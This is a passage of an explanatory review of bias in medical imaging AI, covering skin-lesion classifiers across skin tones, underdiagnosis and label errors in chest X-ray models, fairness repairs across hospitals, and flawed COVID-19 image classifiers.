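Daneshjou and colleagues tried two ways to fix DeepDerm. The first was to train it on its original images with different methods. One method, GroupDRO, minimises the loss for the group with the highest loss. Two others train the network to represent images from different groups in similar ways. None closed the gap between light and dark skin. AUCs were 0.61 to 0.63 on light skin and 0.45 to 0.50 on dark skin.

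The researchers took this as further evidence that the training images were at fault. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because they grouped the images by source and by diagnosis (cancerous or harmless), not by skin tone, so the methods were not set up to protect dark-skinned patients. Grouping by tone might have worked better, though giving some images extra weight cannot make up for images missing from the archive.

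For the second repair, the researchers continued training DeepDerm and the HAM10000 classifier on 60% of DDI, about 390 photographs, and tested them on a held-out 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits. Average AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin for DeepDerm, and to 0.74 and 0.77 for the HAM10000 classifier.

So photographs of dark skin contain enough information for a classifier to do as well on them as on light skin, and training on a few hundred examples was enough to reach that level. Which property of the new photographs caused the improvement is less clear, because they introduced dark skin, uncommon diseases and the clinics' phone cameras all at once, and the test photographs came from the same clinics. Each fifth of the photographs held back for testing also contained only about ten cancers on dark skin.

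### Labels made by eye

Many skin archives take their labels from dermatologists who judged a picture without a biopsy. In the DDI study, dermatologists missed a much larger share of cancers on dark skin than on light skin. The paper's table of results lists their sensitivity as 84% on light skin and 40% on dark, while its text lists 72% and 59%. The table is probably right, because the reported P value of 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ fits the larger gap and is much too low for the smaller one.

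Like the classifiers, the dermatologists were less likely to suspect cancer on dark skin. On common diseases, their votes ranked lesions about equally well in both groups (AUC 0.80 and 0.81), but their sensitivity was 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin.

Daneshjou and colleagues call this label noise that varies with skin tone. "Label bias" is more accurate, because cancers are mislabeled as harmless lesions more often on dark skin. New pictures of cancer on dark skin therefore need biopsy results. The researchers make no claim about dermatologists' work in general, because a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and ask questions.

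### When the disease is unfamiliar

The strongest evidence that skin tone is not the main cause comes from models that identify diseases rather than only look for cancer. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a model that takes up to six photographs and 25 facts about the patient and ranks 419 possible conditions. Google funded the study, and its employees helped design and analyse it. The 2,500 cases came from 22 clinics around San Francisco and were new to the model. An answer counted as correct if the model's first three suggestions included the diagnosis that a panel of dermatologists thought most likely.

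The model was right in 74% of cases photographed by clinic staff and 71% of those photographed by patients, compared with 83% of held-back cases from the same sources as its training data. Several categories of disease predicted its errors, but age, sex and skin type did not. Skin infections such as ringworm and shingles were more common in the clinics than in the training data. When the researchers resampled the clinic cases to match the mix of diseases in training, accuracy rose to 84% for staff photographs and 79% for patients' photographs.

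The researchers' attempts to fix the classifiers show which extra images helped most. The figures below are for clinic cases that they did not use for retraining.

| Change to the model | Accuracy, staff photographs | Accuracy, patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Scores adjusted to the clinics' mix of diseases, no new images | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Random fifth of the clinic cases added to training | 74.2% | 77.1% |
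| A fifth favouring diseases scarce in the original training data | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| The same fifth, retraining only the model's final layer | 84.8% | 83.4% |

A developer who can afford to label only a few hundred cases should choose diseases that are rare in the model's training data.

The study provides much less evidence about dark skin. Only 53 patients in the staff group and 10 in the other were recorded as having skin type V or VI. With 63 patients, an accuracy near 73% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a serious gap. The panel also worked from photographs. If its members misjudged dark skin as the dermatologists in the DDI study did, the study would have counted a model's matching mistakes as correct.

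### Measuring both gaps with public data

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to compare the two effects directly. They used four image models. One was trained on the cancer archives HAM10000 and ISIC 2019, two (DermLIP and MONET) on broader collections of skin images with text, and one (DINOv3) on ordinary pictures. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. The researchers left the models unchanged and trained only a simple final layer to turn the features into diagnoses. They scored the results by balanced accuracy, the share of right answers in each class, averaged over the classes.

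The test on unfamiliar diseases used SCIN, a collection of photographs that members of the public took of their own skin, mostly showing conditions other than cancer. The cancer model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 on eight classes of growth from its own archives to 0.21 on seven broad categories of disease in SCIN, where guessing would give 0.14. DermLIP fell less, from 0.52 to 0.36. The skin-tone test used DDI, where the gap between the best and worst of the three skin-type groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the models. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

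In another test, which needed no final layer, the researchers took each image, found the ten others with the most similar features, and counted how many had the same diagnosis. The cancer model beat chance by 42 percentage points on its own archives but by only 6 on SCIN, while DermLIP beat chance by 23 points on SCIN. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that training on cancer had discarded details that separate eczema from ringworm, because those details don't help distinguish a melanoma from a mole.

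The comparison is less lopsided than the figures of 0.41 and 0.10 to 0.18 suggest. Moving to SCIN changed the camera as well as the diseases, from dermatoscopes to phones. DINOv3, which was not a specialised model, also fell from 0.47 to 0.31, so SCIN's categories are probably harder for any model. The two drops are also on different scales. DDI has only two answers, cancerous and harmless, and guessing scores 0.5, so a gap of 0.14 is more than a quarter of the distance from guessing to a perfect score.

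The skin-tone figure is the best group's score minus the worst group's, so it can't be negative, and each group had only 55 to 77 test images. Even if the model worked equally well on all three groups, I calculate roughly that chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.1. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the study has too few images for firm claims about direction. It also can't show that the effect of skin tone is small.

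### Why the studies differ

These results conflict less with the DDI study than they seem to. Daneshjou and colleagues first tested finished classifiers with cut-offs fixed in advance, as they would be used on patients. The gap closed once they trained the classifiers on DDI photographs, including those of dark skin. Kunwor and colleagues trained their models' final layers on those photographs before testing them, so the small and inconsistent gap they found was in models that had already been partly corrected.

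Rikhye and colleagues did start with a finished model, but they had it suggest three diagnoses from a long list, with no cut-off between cancerous and harmless. Most of their cases were also not growths. If the model were less likely to flag cancer on dark skin, this test would hardly show it.

The evidence that missing diseases matter is stronger than the evidence for skin tone, and it comes from more than these two studies. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, reports that the balanced accuracy of the best entry in a 2019 contest for skin-lesion classifiers fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on a more realistic set of images. Diagnoses absent from its training data were particularly difficult. For skin tone, the DDI study shows a real failure in at least two finished classifiers, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the cancers differed along with skin tone.

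### Vision-language models

Since 2025, researchers have shifted many of their tests to vision-language models, which accept pictures and text together and answer in words. These include general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose makers trained them on much more than skin archives.

Some AI models now come close to dermatologists on common skin complaints. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three inexpensive models with individual dermatologists on 78 SCIN cases. Gemini 3 Flash's first choice matched the consensus of two dermatologists in 29.1% of comparisons, and a third dermatologist's first choice matched it in 28.6%. When any overlap with the two dermatologists' suggestions counted as a match, the model scored 68.4% and the third dermatologist 74.4%. Agreement among the dermatologists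 was low because the cases were unusually hard. The study does not break down its results by skin type.

A gap between skin types reappears in cancer diagnosis. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave all 656 DDI photographs to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for three diagnoses for each. An answer earned 3 points if the right diagnosis came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if it was missing. Gemini averaged 2.10 points for cancers on light skin and 0.65 for those on dark skin, while ChatGPT averaged 1.37 and 0.69. Neither model had a significant gap between light and dark skin on harmless lesions. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly help.

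The rare cancers in DDI could account for most of this gap. If ChatGPT averaged 1.56 points on common cancers and 0.26 on uncommon ones, whatever the skin tone, it would average 1.37 on light skin, where 7 of the 49 cancers were uncommon, and 0.69 on dark skin, where 32 of the 48 were. Those are the averages observed. The mix of diseases cannot explain Gemini's whole gap. Even if Gemini scored 2.45 on common cancers and nothing on uncommon ones, it would have averaged 0.82 on dark skin, a little above the actual 0.65. Bhagwat and colleagues did not separate common from uncommon cancers, so their result is as much a reason to collect pictures of rare cancers as pictures of dark skin.

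Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, found no such decline. They tested GPT-5.2 on dermatoscope images of 92 biopsy-confirmed lesions from each of five skin-tone classes in another archive. The model correctly classified lesions as cancerous or harmless in 63% of cases in the darkest class and 55% in the lightest. But its overall accuracy was 56%, barely better than guessing, which left little room for it to do worse on any one group.

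Specialised models give mixed results across skin tones on rashes and other common conditions. Nijjer, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases*, tested SkinGPT-4 on 300 SCIN cases of conditions such as eczema and psoriasis and found a gap of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin. The sample was small, but rare cancers cannot explain the gap. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Skin-R1*, report that their own model's accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.55 across the six skin types, with no steady trend.

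A larger test suggests that adding pictures of dark skin to the training data helps models recognize common diseases. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*, included 8,220 images from a collection of skin disease on black skin in a training set of about 335,000. On ten common diseases, their model reached about 55% accuracy for the darkest skin types, V and VI, compared with 26% to 31% for MedGemma 1.5 and GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy was lowest for the lightest skin, type I, at 41.4%.

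Besides adding images, Shen and colleagues gave the model an estimate of skin tone and parts that could specialise by tone. Removing those parts reduced accuracy most on skin types V and VI. On DDI, which includes many rare diagnoses, the same model was right in only 7.1% of cases in its worst skin-type group. Pictures of common diseases on dark skin apparently did little to help it diagnose rare ones.

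### Which images to collect

The images a classifier needs depend on its job. A classifier that looks for cancer needs images of biopsied lesions on dark skin, including the cancers that make up a larger share of cases there. Frederickson and colleagues give the example of acral lentiginous melanoma, which grows on the palms, the soles or around the nails and accounts for a larger proportion of melanomas in people with darker skin. An archive that matches the population's skin tones could still leave out such cancers if it keeps its usual list of diagnoses. A classifier that sorts rashes in a general clinic needs images of infections and inflammatory conditions in every skin tone, and more melanoma images would do little to improve it.

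SCIN's makers collected photographs of common skin conditions by advertising alongside web searches, and received 5,033 cases from the public in nine months of 2023. By Nijjer and colleagues' figures, about 14% of the cases are of skin types V and VI. Dermatologists labeled the cases by looking at the photographs, a method that suits many rashes better than cancer.

Local clinics may not need many images if the model was already trained on a wide range of diseases. With ten labelled examples of each SCIN category, Kunwor and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 0.41 from DermLIP and 0.19 from the cancer model.

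Developers can generate artificial pictures where real ones are scarce. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on labelled and unlabelled skin pictures and added its output to a classifier's training data. In one experiment, they limited one sex to at most 100 real training examples. The generated images improved sensitivity to three dangerous cancers by 27% on pictures similar to the training data and by 64% on pictures from an Australian population that supplied no labelled examples. That experiment concerned sex, not skin tone, and the researchers do not propose using generated images instead of collecting representative ones.

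## Chest X-ray classifiers that miss disease more often in some patients

Chest X-rays are plentiful, unlike photographs of disease on dark skin. Three American hospitals have released more than 700,000 of them for research, and developers often train classifiers on these collections. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports on the images. If a classifier seems to miss disease more often in one group of patients, the cause may be the classifier itself, differences in health between groups, or wrong labels.

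### Labels from software that reads reports

In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) labelled 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Their software reads the "impression", the part of a report that sums up the main findings. It first searches for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention of an abnormality as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per abnormality. An X-ray gets the label "no finding" if its report contains no positive or uncertain mention of disease.

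Small details of wording can reverse a label. A radiologist who writes "cannot exclude pneumothorax" thinks the patient may have air around the lung, but software that treats "exclude" as a negation records that there is none. Irvin and colleagues compared their Stanford software with the program used earlier to label another large collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are right, and is 1 for perfect labelling. The Stanford software scored 0.91 at recognising statements that the heart was not enlarged, and the NIH program scored 0.

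The Stanford software scored above 0.9 at finding mentions of most abnormalities. Its lowest score, 0.77, was for "no finding". That label depends on all the others, so if the software overlooks a single phrase, it can label a sick patient as healthy.

Even a perfect reading of the report can give the wrong label for the image. In *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021), one radiologist labelled the reports of 500 X-ray studies without seeing the images, and five others labelled the images without seeing the reports. The report labels had an F1 score of only 0.38 for "no finding" when measured against the majority view of the five. In 101 cases, the image labels included an enlarged heart that the report labels lacked. Radiologists often leave an enlarged heart out of reports on intensive care patients, who have many X-rays in a row, unless something has changed.

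The five image readers were not always the better judges, because they saw one study and no medical history, while a radiologist who wrote "decreased pulmonary edema" had earlier X-rays for comparison. Part of the disagreement also arose because the report reader was instructed to mark only the most specific condition.

Radiologists therefore leave out different findings depending on the ward and the reason for the X-ray. If patient groups differ in ward or reason, their label errors probably differ too.

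### Who gets a false "no finding"

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on the Stanford collection, the NIH collection, a third from Boston called MIMIC-CXR, and all three together. They defined the underdiagnosis rate of a group g as

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, g)

where Y is 1 if the recorded label is "no finding" and Ŷ is 1 if the model's answer is "no finding". It is the share of patients with recorded disease whom the model calls healthy. The researchers concentrated on this error because a hospital might use such a model to decide whom a doctor sees first. A patient with the wrong disease label still gets a doctor's attention, but a patient with a false "no finding" goes to the back of the queue.

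The networks took only the images as input, and the researchers applied the same cut-off to every patient. AUC averaged over all the labels ranged from 0.81 to 0.86.

| Collection | Images | Sex with the higher underdiagnosis rate | Age group with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 371,858 | Female | 0–20 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 223,648 | Female | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 112,120 | Male | Over 80 |
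| All three | 707,626 | Female | 0–20 |

Only MIMIC-CXR included patients' race and insurance. In that dataset, the rate of missed disease was higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients, and higher for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of the affected groups usually had a higher rate still. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest of these combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the differences.

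Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues describe the difference in underdiagnosis between the sexes at Stanford as slight in a supplement to their preprint, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*. Age gaps can be much larger. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a newer type of model, trained on images and text together, had underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR that differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

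The researchers could only partly explain why the NIH collection is an exception. Its hospital admits people because they have an illness being studied there, its labels cover different diseases, and the test set contained only 37 "no finding" images of patients over 80.

The groups with more false "no findings" generally had fewer healthy patients wrongly marked as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis rather than lower accuracy overall, which should raise both kinds of error. They suggested that the models were reproducing, and perhaps amplifying, doctors' tendency to miss disease in the same groups, such as chronic lung disease in Black patients.

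### Other explanations for the gap

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that the experiment could not identify what caused the gap. The groups in these collections differ in age and other characteristics, in how common each disease is, and possibly in how accurate their labels are, and each of these differences can produce a gap.

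Consider how common disease is. In the Stanford collection, "no finding" applies to 7% of white women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. A model that estimates probabilities well combines the rate in the patient's group with the evidence in the image:

odds of "no finding" = odds in the group × R

Here R is how many times more common such an image is among healthy patients than among sick ones. Suppose the model calls a patient healthy when the probability that she is healthy is at least 30%, which is odds of 0.43. The odds of being healthy are 7 to 93, or 0.075, among the older white women and 21 to 79, or 0.27, among the younger Black women. R must therefore be at least 5.7 for the model to call an older white woman healthy, but only 1.6 for a younger Black woman. As a result, more sick patients will be called healthy among the younger Black women, and fewer healthy ones will be called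 sick.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed the same pattern of opposite errors. As they argued, this pattern rules out a general rise in random error, but a model can produce the pattern without learning anything false about either group. The calculation assumes only that the model can tell the groups apart, for instance by recognising signs of age.

It also assumes the labels are correct. The 21% could mean that the younger Black women who had X-rays really were healthier, or that doctors missed more of their disease. As with any low recorded rate of illness, the records alone can't show which is true. Bernhardt and colleagues note that developers can correct for a true difference in health by reweighting the data or adjusting the cut-offs, but if doctors missed disease, experts will probably have to relabel the images.

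They also object to the test. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues drew their test images at random from the same collections as the training images, so both sets contain the same kinds of label errors. If doctors had recorded 20 of 100 sick patients as "no finding", a model that copied the doctors exactly would have a measured underdiagnosis rate of zero, although it missed a fifth of the sick patients. A model that recognised all 100 as sick would appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

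In this example, however, the label errors make an accurate model appear to overdiagnose the group, while the study found the reverse. If the models were accurate, missed diagnoses in the test labels therefore do not explain the reported gap well, and could even have hidden part of it. They could still explain the gap if the models learned from the same missed diagnoses during training.

The critics ran no experiment of their own and said they were not suggesting that the models were fair. Their figures on how common "no finding" is come from Stanford, while the gaps by race and insurance come from Boston. Selection may matter in the Boston dataset, MIMIC-CXR, too. According to the study, it had race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, which excluded about 100,000 X-rays from those comparisons. In a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in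 assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued for separating a group's effect from the effects of other characteristics associated with it.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to the critics. In their original paper, they had already conceded that the labels might contain doctors' biases, and argued that unequal underdiagnosis is harmful even when disease is rarer in one group, because the sick members of that group still go untreated. They had also argued against using a separate cut-off for each group, because small groups provide too little data to set one reliably, each added characteristic multiplies the number of cut-offs, and racial categories have no sharp boundaries.

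Which group fares worse can also depend on the measure. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, with 70 healthy people in the first and 210 in the second. The model correctly gives "no finding" to 80% of the healthy people in both groups, but wrongly gives it to 5% of the sick in the first and 10% in the second. The underdiagnosis rate is therefore twice as high in the second group. Yet 45% of the "no findings" in the first group are wrong (about 47 of 103), compared with 32% in the second (79 of 247). The study's results showed the same kind of reversal. A "no finding" was more often correct for women and younger patients, even though these groups had higher underdiagnosis rates.

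The unequal rates of missed disease are a reason for hospitals to be cautious about using such a model to sort patients, whatever the cause. Testing whether the models learned the gap from doctors' mistakes would require images that experts had labelled without relying on the original reports.

### Recognising race from an X-ray

If labels are wrong for only one group, the effect on a model depends on whether it can tell the groups apart. In the earlier example, doctors recorded only 60% of the illness in group B, so a model that could identify the group estimated a true risk of 50% as 30%. A model that cannot tell B from an equally large group with the same true risk and complete records will estimate 40% for everyone, which is 10 points too low in both groups instead of 20 points too low in B alone.

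In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and obtained AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from three collections. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The networks did almost as well on images from hospitals that had not supplied their training data. Networks trained on other images, such as CT scans and mammograms, could also predict race.

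The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the disease labels with at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, made little difference, and in most cases the networks needed only a ninth of the image. They still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Among the checks on patients' characteristics, training on data with an equal distribution of diseases reduced performance the most, to an AUC of 0.75. That is still well above guessing, but the drop suggests that disease patterns may matter more than the disease labels alone indicated.

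The result varies by type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalise well to other institutions. Its experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples.

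None of this proves that a disease classifier treats patients unfairly. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks specifically to predict race. A network trained to find disease might contain the same information without using it in a diagnosis, or might use it in a way that improves accuracy for everyone. The researchers say their work "did not establish new disparities" in performance. They also write that AI models appear to use their ability to predict race to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but that claim is based on earlier studies, including the disputed one by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, rather than on their own experiments.

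The finding undermines one proposed remedy, removing race from the data, because Gichoya and colleagues found no part of the image they could take out to hide the patient's race.

### Repairs that worked at one hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether disease classifiers contain demographic information, and whether those that contain more of it are less fair. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four labels ("no finding", enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung), four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings of each method and three random starting points.

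The researchers measured how much each trained model had encoded about attributes such as age. They froze the features the model computed from each image and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age group from them. They then compared how well the classifier did with the model's fairness gap, the difference between groups in the rate of false "no findings" or, for other labels, of missed disease. Models that encoded more about age had larger age gaps for "no finding", with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between how much models encoded about race and the racial gap in missed fluid around the lungs was 0.71. Some gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points.

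A correlation across models is what one would expect if the models used demographic features as shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the encoding caused the gaps. A shortcut is a feature, such as a marking that identifies the hospital, that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task.

Several repairs worked well on new images from the same hospital. Two of them, GroupDRO and DANN, could close gaps with little loss in AUC. GroupDRO had not closed the gap between light and dark skin in DeepDerm. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the main network's features, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. For "no finding", however, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups.

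The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. Fairness in Boston correlated negatively with fairness elsewhere in five of 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, and only weakly positively in another three.

A gap can also open when a model moves in the opposite direction, from Stanford to Boston. One "no finding" model had nearly the same underdiagnosis rate for both sexes at Stanford. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A developer who checked only the Stanford images would have considered the model fair.

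Some of these changes may come from the labels. "No finding" applies to 40% of the Boston images and 10% of the Stanford images, although the Stanford software labeled both sets. The hospitals' patients differ, and their reports may too. As the calculation with odds shows, a difference in recorded rates can change a measured gap even if the model reads every image equally well.

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules that a developer with data from only one hospital could use to choose among models of acceptable accuracy. On average over 42 tests, models whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital. Consistent with this, the best training method was DANN, which discourages a model from encoding demographic information in its features.

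The paper reports P values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but they come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same tests and are a poor guide to how much fairer the chosen models were. The evidence on race is also weaker than the number of models suggests, because Stanford's was the only outside collection that recorded it. Hiding demographic information can also make a model worse. Sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer.

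Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that technical measures like this would succeed. The two results are compatible, since DANN does not change the image and only trains the model to encode less information about the patient's group. Reducing that information may help even if nobody can remove it completely.

### Auditing with flawed labels

Bernhardt and colleagues argued that faulty test labels distort fairness audits, but they did not measure the effect. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) have since measured it in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, using 1,506 MRI scans of breast cancer. Each scan had one tumour outline by expert radiologists and another by software, and the software's outlines were less accurate for younger women.

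The researchers trained a model on the experts' outlines, with 349 patients in each of three age groups. They scored it by the Dice coefficient, which measures how much two outlines overlap and is 1 for a perfect match. The gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.0399 when they scored the model against the experts' outlines, but 0.0559 when they scored the same model against the software's, an overstatement of 40%. The model lost points for some young women's tumours that it had outlined correctly, because the software's outlines were wrong.

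The exact percentage is uncertain because, with groups of this size, each gap has a margin of error of about 0.03. Flawed labels can also hide a gap. A model trained on the software's outlines could repeat the software's mistakes, and an audit against those same outlines would miss them.

Parikh and colleagues trained such a model and checked it against the experts. Its gap was 0.0661, 66% wider than the gap for the model trained on experts' outlines. The biased labels also lowered average accuracy in every age group, by 0.051 for the youngest women and 0.025 for the oldest. They did not cause the whole gap, since a gap of 0.0399 remained with expert labels. Giving each age group the same number of easy and hard cases barely reduced that remaining gap. Younger women's tumours were larger on average and varied more in size, which may have made them harder to learn.

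Most collections have no second set of expert labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, propose a way to look for biased outlines without one. They divide the data into parts and predict the outlines in each part with a model trained on the others. Pixels where the model confidently disagrees with the recorded outline count as suspected errors. They then compare how common suspected errors are in each group and check whether the outlines tend to be too large or too small.

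The comparison can reveal a pattern that an overall score would hide, such as one group's outlines being consistently too large. It can also mislead, because a model trained on biased outlines may repeat the bias with confidence and may make more errors in one group. So the researchers treat the results as estimates that need checking against independent labels.

### Groups that the records do not name

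All these audits compare groups defined by recorded characteristics. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a tool that finds groups automatically. It clusters images using a classifier's predictions and a description of each image from a separate general-purpose model. The researchers then check which recorded characteristics are unusually common in each cluster.

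The researchers applied the tool to a classifier for enlarged hearts, trained on an extended version of the Stanford collection. Across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as age, sex, race and the direction of the X-ray beam, the classifier's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%. Across the 15 clusters that the tool found, it ranged from 10% to 98%. The clusters were related more strongly to how staff took the X-ray than to who the patient was. One of the worst clusters contained many patients with pacemakers, which the researchers could identify only because someone had annotated pacemakers in a small sample of the images.

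The range is wider partly because the tool uses the classifier's predictions, so it can group together images that the classifier calls positive. In the cluster with 98% sensitivity, the classifier also called 98% of the patients without an enlarged heart positive. But it ranked the patients in that cluster badly too, with an AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.86 overall. Two clusters of patients with tubes and other devices had sensitivities of 39% and 15%, a difference that remains unexplained because nothing on record distinguished the two groups.

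The same study's ordinary comparison by race differs from the underdiagnosis study's result. The classifier found 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in white patients, but it also raised more false alarms in Black patients. The accuracy figures imply that the label was more common among Black patients (roughly 21%, compared with 14%). If "no finding" is also more common among Black patients, a model that predicts each label more often in the group where it is more common would miss fewer of their enlarged hearts but give them more false "no findings". Auditing one label is therefore not enough to show which group a model serves worse.

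Developers of medical AI seldom publish even basic comparisons between patient groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% on age groups, and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic status. The agency had approved 1,247 AI-assisted devices by May 2025. According to Yang and colleagues, the agency does not require developers to test a model on data from outside institutions.

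*AI in medical imaging may exaggerate health inequities*, a trade-press report on a study of medical imaging competitions, says that 61% of the data lacked demographic information such as race, age and sex, and that none of the competitions tested entries for bias. Of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, only those from Boston and Stanford recorded race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that future collections include patients' self-reported race where possible. Without it, auditors can't compare a model's results across racial groups, even though the model can still infer race from the image.

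## COVID-19 image classifiers built on hastily pooled data

The chest X-ray archives from Boston, Stanford and the NIH each contain images of sick and healthy patients from the same hospital. No such archive existed for COVID-19 in early 2020, so many developers took images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of other patients from another. A classifier could do well on these images by telling the sources apart.

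*COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and Dao, 2020) described the first public set, 123 chest X-rays gathered from websites and publications. By June, the set had grown to 679 images of 412 people from 26 countries, according to *COVID-19 Image Data Collection: Prospective Predictions Are the Future* (2020). Comparison images came from older archives. In *COVID-Net* (2020), Wang, Lin and Wong combined five public repositories into COVIDx, a dataset of 13,975 X-rays, 358 of which showed COVID-19. All the healthy patients in COVIDx came from one repository, which supplied no COVID-19 cases.

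### Sixty-two studies, none fit for clinical use

Michael Roberts and colleagues searched for every paper from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT scans (three-dimensional images built from X-rays taken at many angles). Their review, led by the University of Cambridge, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They found 2,212 studies, of which 415 looked relevant and 320 remained after a full reading. They excluded 258 of these for not documenting their methods well enough and examined the other 62 in detail. They concluded that none of the models in those 62 papers was of potential clinical use.

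The university's summary applies this verdict to more than 300 models. But for most of them, the reviewers established only that the paper was poorly documented, which does not show how well the model worked.

The reviewers rated 55 of the 62 studies at high risk of bias in at least one of four areas (patients, inputs, diagnoses and analysis) and could not rule it out for the other seven. Papers on X-rays reported accuracies of 88% to 99%, but 48 of the 62 studies tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.

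A larger review, *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, covered 463 publications from 2020 and also found flaws in the vast majority, but identified 12 that met substantially higher standards. The two reviews' findings are compatible, since a study can be much better than most others and still fall short of what a hospital needs.

### Duplicates, children and doubtful diagnoses

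Some studies tested their models on images that were also in their training data. A network can memorise training images, so repeats inflate its score. If a network is right about 70% of new images, but a fifth of the test images are repeats that it has memorised, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. Different images of the same person can have a similar effect. Cohen's collection had more images than people, so developers had to keep each person's images together, in either the training set or the test set.

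Merging collections hid duplicates. The Cambridge team used the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets assembled from others and released under a new name. The makers of one did not notice that one of the collections they combined already contained another. In another case, researchers reported a test on outside data, but that data included both collections they had used for training.

Sixteen of the 62 papers took their comparison images from a pneumonia archive whose patients were all aged one to five. A classifier trained on these images and on images of adults with COVID-19 can succeed by telling children from adults, without detecting the disease. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes a study that used 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and 50 healthy ones from this archive, and reported 98%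 accuracy.

The diagnoses were often uncertain too. Anyone could upload images to many of the public repositories, and nobody guaranteed that the patients had tested positive. Of the 33 papers that used private data, 24 based the diagnosis on a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, or an antibody test. A few based it on someone's reading of the same images the model was given, so the model only had to reproduce that reading. Images from publications also tend to show severe or unusual cases, whereas a useful tool would detect the disease early.

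### A classifier that recognises only the hospital

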